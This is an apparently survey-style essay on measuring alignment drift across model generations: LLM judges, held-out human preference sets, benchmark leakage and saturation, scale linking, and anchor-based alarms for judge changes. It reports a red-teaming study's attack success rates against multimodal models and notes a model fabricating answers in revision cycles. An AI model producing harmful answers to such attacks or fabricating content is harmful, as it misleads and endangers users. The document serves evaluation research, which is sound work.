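Human raters can replace the judge. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested eight models that accept both images and text: four older releases and their successors from the same developers. Every model received the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers wrote to provoke harmful answers. People rated the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) without knowing which model had written it, giving 82,256 ratings.

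The study reports each model's attack success rate, which closely follows the share of ratings above 1. The next two columns come from the study's counts of individual ratings.

| Older and newer model | Attack success rate | Ratings of 3 or more | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
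| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable, while the other two families became slightly less vulnerable. The GPT result depends on whether we count mild harm. Ratings of 2, for mild harm, rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while ratings of moderate harm or worse became less common. For Claude, both became more common.

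The raters changed as well. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the total of 29 participants implies that nobody rated both sets. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, GPT-5 would look worse than GPT-4o even if their answers were equally harmful. The statistical analysis allows for differences in severity between individuals, but with no shared raters, it can separate harsher raters from more harmful models only by assuming that the two groups were equally severe on average. The comparison between groups is also less certain. The standard error for GPT-5 against GPT-4o was 0.24, compared with about 0.07 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 against GPT-4o, two models rated by the same people.

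The drop in outright refusals is too large for a change of raters to explain easily. GPT-4o refused outright in 63% of ratings and GPT-5 in under 1%. GPT-5 usually engaged with the prompt harmlessly instead. Refusals and harmless answers both get a harm rating of 1, so the harm scale alone would not have shown the biggest change in behaviour between the two models.

### Indices that measure change without judging it

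Some methods do without a judge and measure how far a model's outputs have moved from a baseline. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four such distances into a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × spread + 0.21 × format + 0.12 × words

The meaning term turns the old and new answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and measures the angle between them. The spread term compares whole collections of embeddings. The format term covers features such as length and number of lines, and the word term compares how often each word appears. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using human labels of whether answers had drifted substantially on 18 tasks.

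The index measures how much an answer changes, but not whether the change is good or bad. If "take two tablets a day" becomes "take nine tablets a day", the word term is 0.2 and adds 0.024 to the index, and the other terms would probably be small because the sentences are almost identical. A clumsy answer that the model rewrites as a clear list could score much higher, even though that change would please people and the dosage change would alarm them.

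The results show the same problem. Across 189 tasks, the average index was 0.320 for coding and 0.354 for truthfulness, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 0.12. Yet there were no violations of the experiment's explicit rules in the coding tasks and 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about model generations, because its "improvement cycles" consisted of prompting Qwen3-8B to revise its answers, without retraining it.

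Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures divergence from a baseline that may itself be misaligned. A series that starts far from human intent and stays there would have a perfect score. Developers can still use the index as an inexpensive way to flag answers for human raters to review.

### When generations are close in ability

Developers usually justify a judge by showing that it ranks models in nearly the same order as people do. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found that this agreement depends on comparing models of very different ability. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the judge and people order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, τ is 1 when the judge and people agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half.

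Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.869 with the human rankings on Arena. For pairs of models less than 2 points apart on the test, τ fell to 0.196. Ignoring ties, the test and the human rankings agreed on which model was better in about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of the close ones. Recent papers had reported improvements of roughly 2 points on the test. For *Arena-Hard*, another automatic test, τ fell from 0.773 to 0.207 when only pairs within the same 2-point margin were counted.

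The high overall figures come partly from easy comparisons. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on evaluating search systems, notes that adding more systems of varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Successive generations are often close in ability, so the figure relevant to drift is closer to the lower one.

Some of the disagreement must come from the human ratings, because Arena's are also least reliable for nearly equal models. The rankings date from May 2024, and today's judges may do better. But by the formula, a shift of 0.2 in the judge's average error can still reverse the verdict when people's scores for two models differ by 0.1, though it hardly matters when they differ by 2 points.

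A frozen reference model can make it harder to tell two models apart. If it is much stronger or much weaker than both, it wins or loses nearly every comparison, and the two models get almost the same score. A reference that suited generation 0 may therefore be useless by generation 10. Using several references helped in one case. For pairs less than 2 points apart, the WildBench test had a τ of 0.455 when it averaged over three reference models, while each reference on its own gave 0 or less. But averaging tripled the number of comparisons, and Xu and colleagues found no consistent gain when they spread a fixed budget over several references on AlpacaEval.

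Comparing generation 10 directly with generation 0 avoids some of this trouble, because any accumulated drift should be larger than the difference between adjacent generations. But the frozen judge must then score answers unlike any that existed when it was frozen, and it may be less accurate on them.

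## Building a held-out set of human preferences

Only human verdicts can show whether a frozen judge is still accurate on answers from later model generations. A held-out preference set is a collection of these verdicts, made by people comparing pairs of answers, that no model or judge under test trains on. A developer can test any new judge on the stored pairs, but each verdict applies only to the two answers compared, so testing a new model generation requires new verdicts on its answers.

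### Prompts and answers

The prompts limit which kinds of drift the set can reveal, so they should resemble what users ask. For *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew mostly on unpublished questions that people had put to a chatbot and agreed to share. They filtered about 3,000 candidates by software and by hand, leaving 1,865. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used model tests, because overlap would let developers who train for those tests accidentally train for the new one too.

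Real questions vary a lot, which makes small differences harder to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that results varied 1.5 times less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a small curated set of questions, than on Arena, and recommends curated questions for ranking models on a tight budget. They are less suited to measuring drift, which may appear on topics the curator didn't think of. They also may not reduce the number of judgments needed, because the closest model pairs were harder to separate on MT-Bench, where a tenth were within 4.7 points of an even split, compared with 8.2 points on Arena.

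For each prompt, the developer then samples answers from several generations, using the settings that real users get. Pairs that compare the newest generation with generation 0 show accumulated change. Pairs from a single generation are also useful, because a judge that selects training data often compares two answers by the same model, as in the pipeline of *Human or Synthetic?*. Storing spare answers from every generation is worthwhile, since the developer can't sample more from a deleted model.

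Close calls make the labels look unreliable, but removing them can hide drift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers, and found that raters clearly disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) also kept only pairs on which experts strongly agreed. People score above 90% on that test and Gemini 3 Pro scores 75–80%, so a judge's errors there are hard to excuse. But in the earlier toy case, only 52.5% of people preferred answer A to answer B, so a consensus filter would remove every such pair and all evidence of the drift.

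A developer can instead collect extra close calls on purpose and correct for the oversampling afterwards. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) did something similar with 168 generated images, taking seven from each combination of experimental condition and judge score so that easy cases would not dominate. It then weighted each image by how common its combination was in the full collection. Without the weights, the estimate of the judge's bias in one condition was off by more than 0.38 points on the rating scale.

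### Raters and their labels

The choice of raters partly determines what the set measures. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that raters' backgrounds, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement can all change how a trained model behaves. It also cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. No pool of raters is neutral, so the developer has to describe the chosen pool precisely enough to recruit a similar one three years later.

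Each pair needs several raters, and their individual votes are worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement by hand. Length played a part in 38% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while factual or other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore a matter of taste, and storing only the majority verdict would erase it. The individual votes are also needed to detect overconfidence in automated judges. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

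RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions that have many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers.

A fixed budget can go toward more pairs or more raters per pair. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real datasets with many ratings per item. They randomly altered between 10% and 40% of one model's responses and checked whether a statistical test could detect that it was worse. With 30% altered, one rater per comment was the most economical design for comparing majority verdicts on social media comments rated for toxicity. With the same share altered in a set of chatbot conversations,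 measures that compare the whole spread of opinion needed 40 to 100 raters per conversation. A sensible compromise for measuring drift is to collect three to five votes on every pair and perhaps twenty on a random sample of them.

The toxicity study also shows why each vote needs an anonymous code for its rater. Each person had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored this, 500 labels seemed enough to detect the worse model by accuracy, again with 30% of its responses altered. When it kept the batches together, 2,500 were needed. An unusually strict rater affects every comment in the batch, so twenty ratings from one person carry less information than twenty from different people. The codes also make it possible to spot raters whose standards change.

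Besides the vote and the code, the record for each label should contain:

- the date, and the exact wording of the instructions
- the rater pool and how the developer recruited it
- the order of the two answers, the time the rater took, and whether the rater could look things up
- the version and sampling settings of the models that wrote the answers

If any of these details is missing, nobody can ask the same question again, and a later change in the verdicts might come from new instructions.

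### How many pairs

Suppose a judge agrees with the human verdict on a share p of all pairs that the developer might have collected. To estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the set needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| True agreement rate | Pairs for ±5 points | Pairs for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 |
| 75% | 289 | 1,801 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 |

Narrowing the margin of error from 5 points to 2 takes 6.25 times as many pairs, or 2,401. Lambert puts the price of a human preference at a dollar or more, so having three raters judge each pair would cost at least $7,200.

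Drift is harder to measure precisely than a single score because it is a change between two measurements. If an old and a new judge score the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. When these make up a share d of the set, detecting a change of m 80% of the time takes about 2.8² × d / m² pairs in total. With d at 20%, a 5-point change needs about 630 pairs and a 2-point change about 3,900.

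These figures apply to the set as a whole, and each topic the developer wants to track separately needs the same number of pairs. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts on following precise instructions. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% on them, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so a 5-point drop on those prompts could easily be chance.

Asking people which of two generations they prefer requires a different sample-size calculation. By Lee's rule, detecting a preference nine times out of ten takes about 2.63 / δ² votes, where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. That is 731 votes if people prefer the newer generation 56% of the time, and 6,575 if they prefer it 52% of the time. These are best cases, because the rule excludes ties, and allowing for them raises the number. Many comparisons are this close. On Arena, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 votes were within 10 points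 of an even split. Lee also proved that when the preference is spread thinly over all types of prompt, no allocation of votes among the types can make up for having too few.

### The highest score a judge can reach

Even a judge with perfect information about the rater pool would disagree with many raters. If a share q of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair, a judge that always picks that answer matches a randomly chosen rater with probability q. No judge can do better without information about which rater was chosen, so the best possible agreement rate is the average of q over all pairs.

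If nine in ten raters agree on 60% of the pairs, and raters split 55 to 45 on the other 40%, the highest agreement a judge can expect with a single rater's labels is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76%. A judge that scores 74% is therefore two points below the maximum, even though it is 26 points below 100%.

The ceiling also depends on the number of raters per pair. On the same pairs, the perfect judge agrees with the majority of three raters 81% of the time and with the majority of fifteen 86% of the time, because a larger group's majority is more likely to match the pool's true preference. If the developer switched from three raters to fifteen partway through a chart, the same judge would appear to improve by 5 points.

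Estimating the ceiling from a few votes overstates it. If the pool is evenly divided on a pair, the true value of q is 50%, but three raters must split either 3–0 or 2–1, and on average 75% of them will side with their own majority. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) criticises earlier work on disagreement for ignoring this type of bias. One remedy is to divide the raters randomly into two halves and measure how often the halves reach the same verdict.

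The measured drop in human agreement from older to newer systems can depend heavily on how agreement is calculated. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of older speech synthesis systems, whose recordings contain audible defects, with ratings of four modern commercial ones. Individual listeners matched the majority 88.7% of the time on the older recordings and 76.4% on the modern ones, but this calculation used only pairs with a clear majority and counted each listener's own vote toward that majority. When the researchers split the fifteen listeners for each modern pair into halves, the two halves agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, compared with 81% for the older recordings.

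Listeners disagreed less when one recording was plainly broken. People may likewise disagree more about text as successive generations lose their obvious faults. The ceiling set by human agreement would then fall, and the judge's agreement rate would fall with it, even if the judge were as good as ever. To distinguish this from drift, a developer has to re-estimate the ceiling whenever they add new pairs to the set and plot it beside the judge's score.

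### Keeping the set out of training

Test sets still leak in the most obvious way, by being copied into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models, which had only been pretrained, a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models wrote out complete test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. Marking each leaked question as wrong lowered the average score by 1.3 points for one model and 16.6 for another. A developer can run the same check on a preference set, though it will miss a model that has learned from a question without memorising its wording.

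A held-out set can also leak without exact copies of its items appearing in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three documented routes. Training and test items may come from the same source, such as two messages from one user's conversation. Test items may be near-duplicates of training items, which a search for identical text won't catch. And developers may consult the same held-out set repeatedly, which inflates scores even if nobody trains on its items. Suppose a team tries 50 reward models that are all right 75% of the time and keeps the one that scores highest on 385 pairs. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 5 points above its true accuracy by luck alone.

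The developer should hold out whole users rather than single messages, log every use of the set, and keep part of it sealed for rare checks. The people who train the models should see only summary scores. Running a judge model on another company's servers is a further risk because it gives that company a copy of the questions. Running an open-weight judge on the developer's own machines avoids this.

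A common precaution with public tests is to use only recent ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) chose benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model, which left little time for them to leak into the training data. This works for a single model, but a set for measuring drift has to serve future generations too. It will exist before nearly all of them are trained, so keeping it secret is the only way to prevent leakage.

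### How RewardBench aged

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model should score the better one higher. Many of the prompts came from existing public tests. Two years later, it barely distinguishes between good reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares eleven models with average scores between 86.7% and 93.6%, and Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a top score of 97.8%.

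This kind of saturation makes a set effectively smaller. If every judge gets the same 1,800 of 2,000 pairs right, only the other 200 can show a difference between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that leakage makes this worse, since only the few items that are both hard and unexposed still provide useful signal.

RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, offers four answers per prompt, only one of them right in most subjects. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 93.1% to 73.1%. Part of the drop comes from the format. If the model still had a 93.1% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right answer 80.7% of the time. If it instead always picked correctly on most prompts and chose at random on the rest,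 it would score 89.7%. By this rough estimate, the new format explains between 3 and 12 of the 20 points, and harder questions or earlier tuning to the old test must explain the rest.

There is some evidence that other developers tuned their reward models to the first version of the test. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without optimising for either version, and for 17 of these, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, and Malik and colleagues interpret this as a sign of tuning.

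The best model in Malik and colleagues' table scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Newly trained reward models in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reached at most 74.4%. Wizwand lists a score of 92.1% but doesn't name the model, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the gap between the best score and 100% on the second version has roughly halved.

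*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints a comparison on RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts. One 8-billion-parameter reward model averages 64.7%, and a later model of the same size and series averages 96.0%. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, which describes reward models of this kind, reports that the training data came from a pool of 40 million preference pairs that people and language models had sorted together. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from training data that resembles the test.

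Researchers also use public test sets for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 prompts from each of five RewardBench 2 subjects to refine its judging instructions and tested on the rest. That split is proper, but a later judge built on those instructions has already been indirectly exposed to some of the benchmark.

An average can hide drift in these sets, as it did in Kaplan's tests of behaviour. *VERA* (2026) adapted judges to public data that contained no dedicated safety training and then ran them on RewardBench 2. The 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety questions fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its average over all subjects fell by only 1.7 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge's safety score fell by 24 points, while its average rose slightly.

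RewardBench 2 is also not quite a set of human preferences, because Malik and colleagues deliberately labelled answers for correctness to avoid subjective votes. For the 475 factual questions, they labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate if two language models agreed on it, and spot-checked the labels. Errors that both models make can therefore end up in the answer key. The scores also would not change if people's preferences did.

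Held-out sets also go out of date as the world changes. In the speech study, a program called SCOREQ picked the recording that listeners preferred 90.9% of the time on the older systems but 50.2% of the time on the commercial ones. Testing it only on the old recordings would have hidden that drop. Users also stop asking about superseded software, and an answer that was right when people labelled it may now be wrong. Comparing the set with a yearly sample of current questions will show how much of what people ask it still covers.

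### Replacing items without breaking the series

The developer eventually has to replace ageing items, and the new ones will be harder or easier than the old, so the two sets should overlap for a while. If the old judge still runs, it can score both sets, and the gap between its results shows the difference in difficulty. If it doesn't, the sets need some shared items to connect their scales. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, explain that education researchers need such a link before they can say whether competence has changed between two tests, and that they usually make it with questions common to both.

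The calculation rests on a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the item's difficulty. For a choice between two answers, where guessing is right half the time, a simple version is

P(right) = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the old judge got 80% of the old items right, and the new judge gets 85% on the old items that the developer kept and 70% on the new ones. If the kept items are typical of the old set and their difficulty is set at 0, the formula gives abilities of 0.41 for the old judge and 0.85 for the new one, and a difficulty of 1.25 for the new items. The old judge would have scored 65% on the new items. Raw scores would fall from 80% to 70%, although the new judge is about 5 points better on either set.

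*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak et al., 2026) applies a more elaborate form of this idea to language model benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each item in an initial dataset from the results of many reference models, groups similar items, and keeps the most typical item of each group as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, it estimates the new items' difficulties while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. The usual alternative is to re-estimate every difficulty each time, which shifts the scale and makes old results incomparable. Fixing the anchors avoids this, and the developer doesn't have to rerun old models.

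They tested the method on two collections of about 400 models each, adding the datasets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within 2–3 points, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the true one. Choosing the items that best separated strong models from weak ones as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing a representative spread. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that when some models always pass an item and others always fail it, the item's difficulty can't be estimated from its average pass rate.

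The method has three drawbacks for measuring drift. Habba and colleagues tested it on questions that have right answers, and divided human preferences may not fit the same formula. It also needs dozens of reference models, and about 100 for one of their two collections. A developer with five old judges doesn't have that many, although public reward models could fill the gap, since Malik and colleagues ran 113 of them. Finally, its error of 2–3 points is as large as the drift that a set of 2,401 pairs is meant to detect. Small overlaps are even less precise. With 100 shared pairs, a score of 85% has a margin of error of 7 points either way, which carries over to every later point on the chart.

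Leaked anchors are especially damaging. If the new judge was trained on them, it will do better on them than its ability warrants, and the formula will overestimate both the judge's ability and the difficulty of the new items. Re-estimating the link with different subsets of the anchors left out can expose a few bad items, but not a leak of the whole set.

The human labels need an overlap too. If the rater pool or the instructions have changed, the new raters should relabel a sample of the old pairs, so the developer can see how much of the shift comes from the raters or their instructions. The published chart should mark the date of the change, show both sets of scores for the overlap, and give the margin of error for linking the old scores to the new ones. Readers can then decide whether to trust a trend that spans the change.

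## Checking each new judge against human labels

Overlapping sets keep a series of scores comparable when the questions change. To measure the effect of changing the judge, the developer freezes part of the held-out set, including its human labels, as an anchor set and has every new judge score it.

The figure to watch is the gap, which is the judge's score for an item minus the human label. If the old judge's average gap was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the new judge's is 0.03, the new judge is 0.07 stricter on average. A new model generation can't affect this figure, because the anchor set contains none of its answers.

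For any one item, the human label drops out of the comparison:

(new judge's score − label) − (old judge's score − label) = new judge's score − old judge's score

A developer who kept the old judge's scores could therefore measure the shift without any labels, but would need labels to tell whether the shift is an improvement. In the example, the new judge is closer to people than the old one was. If the old judge had been only 0.03 too lenient, the same shift would have left the new judge 0.04 too harsh, about as wrong as before.

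The shift also helps to separate the model part of a reported change from the judge part. In the earlier example, the score rose from 7.0 to 7.4. If the new judge scores the anchors 0.7 higher than the old one did, the judge part is +0.7 and the model part is −0.3. This holds only if the judge's scores shifted by the same amount on the new model's answers as on the anchors.

Stored anchor scores remain useful after the old judge becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit of twelve essay-scoring judges in *LLM Judges as Raters*, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model. Sunkavalli could still use the scores already collected to compare it with its successor.

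### Turning gaps into an alarm

A developer who replaces a judge on a known date can run the whole anchor set at once, but one who rents a judge from another company has to keep re-scoring anchors and decide after every new score whether the judge has changed. A common approach is a rolling z-test, which raises an alarm when the average of recent gaps differs from its old value by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. The 5% applies to a single test, so repeating the test after every score creates many chances of a false alarm. When Li ran it on streams in which nothing changed, it raised an alarm on 75% of them.

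Li's alternative treats the evidence as winnings in a game of chance. Judge scores and human labels both run from 0 to 1, and a formula rescales the gap to the same range:

rescaled gap = (judge's score − label + 1) / 2

A rescaled gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the label agree, and a higher gap means that the judge is more generous than the label. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set once. Its average rescaled gap becomes the baseline, so a consistently generous judge doesn't set off the alarm.

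From then on, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each re-scoring multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + bet × (rescaled gap − baseline)

A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter, with the subtraction reversed. Each bet's size may depend only on earlier gaps, and a cap on the bets stops the money from falling below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the rescaled gap equals the baseline on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy has an expected profit.

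The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the game lasts. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the judge has changed, and the team can look at it after every score without raising the risk of a false alarm. There are two gamblers for each scoring criterion, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches

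threshold = 2 × number of criteria / accepted rate of false alarms

With one criterion and an accepted rate of 5%, the threshold is 2 × 1 / 0.05 = 40. Suppose a new judge scores every anchor 0.07 higher than the old one. Rescaling halves the difference to 0.035, so a bet of 1 multiplies the money by 1.035 each time. After 107 re-scorings the gambler has 39.7 units, and the 108th takes the total past 40.

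A bet of 2 would reach the threshold in 55 re-scorings if every anchor had the same gap, but real gaps vary, and large bets lose heavily on anchors with unfavourable gaps. If the rescaled gaps had a standard deviation of 0.15, the best constant bet would be about 1.5 and would reach the threshold in roughly 140 re-scorings. Li's method adjusts the bet as it goes, using the average and spread of the gaps so far.

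### Deciding whether the model or the judge has changed

Li designed the anchor alarm to work alongside a monitor for a product in use. In that monitor, a cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a quality alarm goes off when the scores fall. Because a stricter judge can set off the quality alarm too, Li's rule combines the two alarms, with a waiting period called the guard window, and returns one of three verdicts:

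- "none" if neither alarm has gone off
- "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm, without it, or within the guard window after it
- "system" if the quality alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm

The verdict is "judge" even if the product has also become worse, because the quality alarm depends on a judge that has changed. The developer then has to reassess the product with a judge whose gap is known.

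The tests used answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR, a collection of summaries of online posts, both with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. Li used 200 anchors, re-scored one for every five items, and accepted a 10% false alarm rate. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the judge but received a stricter prompt telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt.

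| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version, change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, verdict "judge", guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, verdict "judge", guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change, false "judge" verdict | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change, false alarm from the rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The version change shows that anchors can detect a small shift, but it hardly tests the rule, because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could not have set it off. The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowered scores on most criteria and triggered false quality alarms. In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in that half too.

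Detecting the new version took a median of 498 items on HelpSteer2, or about 100 re-scorings. Weaker anchor checks are much slower. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the method detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs. In a simulation where only the judge changed, becoming 0.25 stricter, this reduced check with a guard window of 50 items wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The quality alarm went off long before the anchor re-scorings provided enough evidence of a change in the judge.

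### What an average shift can hide

Li's alarm tracks the average gap on each criterion, and that average can stay the same even when the judge changes completely. In the earlier toy table, the judge's preferred tone rose from 4 to 6 over four generations, while people always preferred 4.5. Suppose the anchor set contains one answer with a tone of 4 and one with a tone of 6.

| Anchor | People's score | First judge (prefers 4) | Last judge (prefers 6) |
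|---|---|---|---|
| Tone 4 | 95 | 100 | 80 |
| Tone 6 | 85 | 80 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Both judges have an average gap of zero, so an alarm based on the average would miss that the last judge ranks the two answers in the opposite order from people. The change is visible in the gaps for the individual answers, which go from +5 and −5 to −15 and +15.

Zhang and Yang propose a model of judging that separates such cases. A judge assesses an item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, weights the assessments, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score. Each part can change when a new version arrives:

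- If only the constant changes, the whole scale shifts and the order of the items stays the same. The developer can recalibrate the old scores.
- If the weights change, some items swap places. Two items with the same old score may now deserve different ones, so no formula based on old scores can repair them. The developer has to score the old items again with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
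- If the conversion flattens, items of different quality get the same score. The judge has lost its ability to discriminate, and the developer should not use it.

Their tests on stored research proposals produced an example of each. The table gives, in standard deviations, the average shift on ordinary proposals and the difference between the scores of sound and flawed proposals. The last two columns give rank agreement as Kendall's τ, first between the old and new versions and then between two runs of the same version.

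| Replacement | Average shift | Sound versus flawed, old → new | Old against new | Same version twice (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Between versions, Qwen's scores mostly shifted up or down together, while Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. Gemma's average score moved little, but its new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. The new version was probably also the better judge, since its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of soundness, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer could reasonably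 adopt it but would still be unable to compare its scores with the old ones.

The new version of Mistral could no longer separate sound proposals from flawed ones by score and rated nearly all of them the same. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal and listed more defects for the flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version had no such problem when judging computer code. An audit of a judge therefore applies only to the prompt and kind of material it tested.

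Zhang and Yang tested whether greater factual knowledge explains why newer versions of Qwen and Gemma score proposals differently. They gave the old and new versions the same factual notes about each proposal. The notes closed little of the gap in scores, and the tests ruled out an effect of 0.14 standard deviations or more.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turn these distinctions into an audit that a developer can run before using a new judge. It has 48 anchors, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary proposals chosen without regard to quality. Scoring them with both versions takes about 200 calls to the judges. The developer then asks three questions in order:

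1. Has the new judge stopped discriminating? The warning signs are that more than half of its scores are the same number, or that sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations. If so, the developer should not use it.
2. Has the order changed by more than chance? It has if the old and new versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second run. If so, the developer should score the old items again or keep the old judge.
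3. Do more than 10% of the anchors move across the pass mark? If so, the developer should recalibrate.

Taken literally, the second question would flag every replacement for which Zhang and Yang measured it. Qwen's two versions agreed with each other at 0.61, less than each agreed with itself (0.68 and 0.70), yet Zhang and Yang treat that replacement as mainly a shift in scale. Some reordering seems normal, so a developer has to decide how much to tolerate. Someone tracking average scores can tolerate more than someone using the judge to select training data.

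The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing results from the three open-weight families, then tested them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash. The audit recommended recalibration in both cases. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly, as long as the set was chosen to include both sound and flawed items.

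### How far judges move

Sunkavalli's audit measured how much scores shift when a newer version replaces a hosted model. Its twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored each essay three times. Five pairs of judges were successive versions from the same company.

| Older → newer judge | Change in average score |
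|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The direction varied even within the Sonnet family, which became more lenient and then much stricter. A developer who checked only the correlation with human grades would have missed most of this. The twelve judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average.

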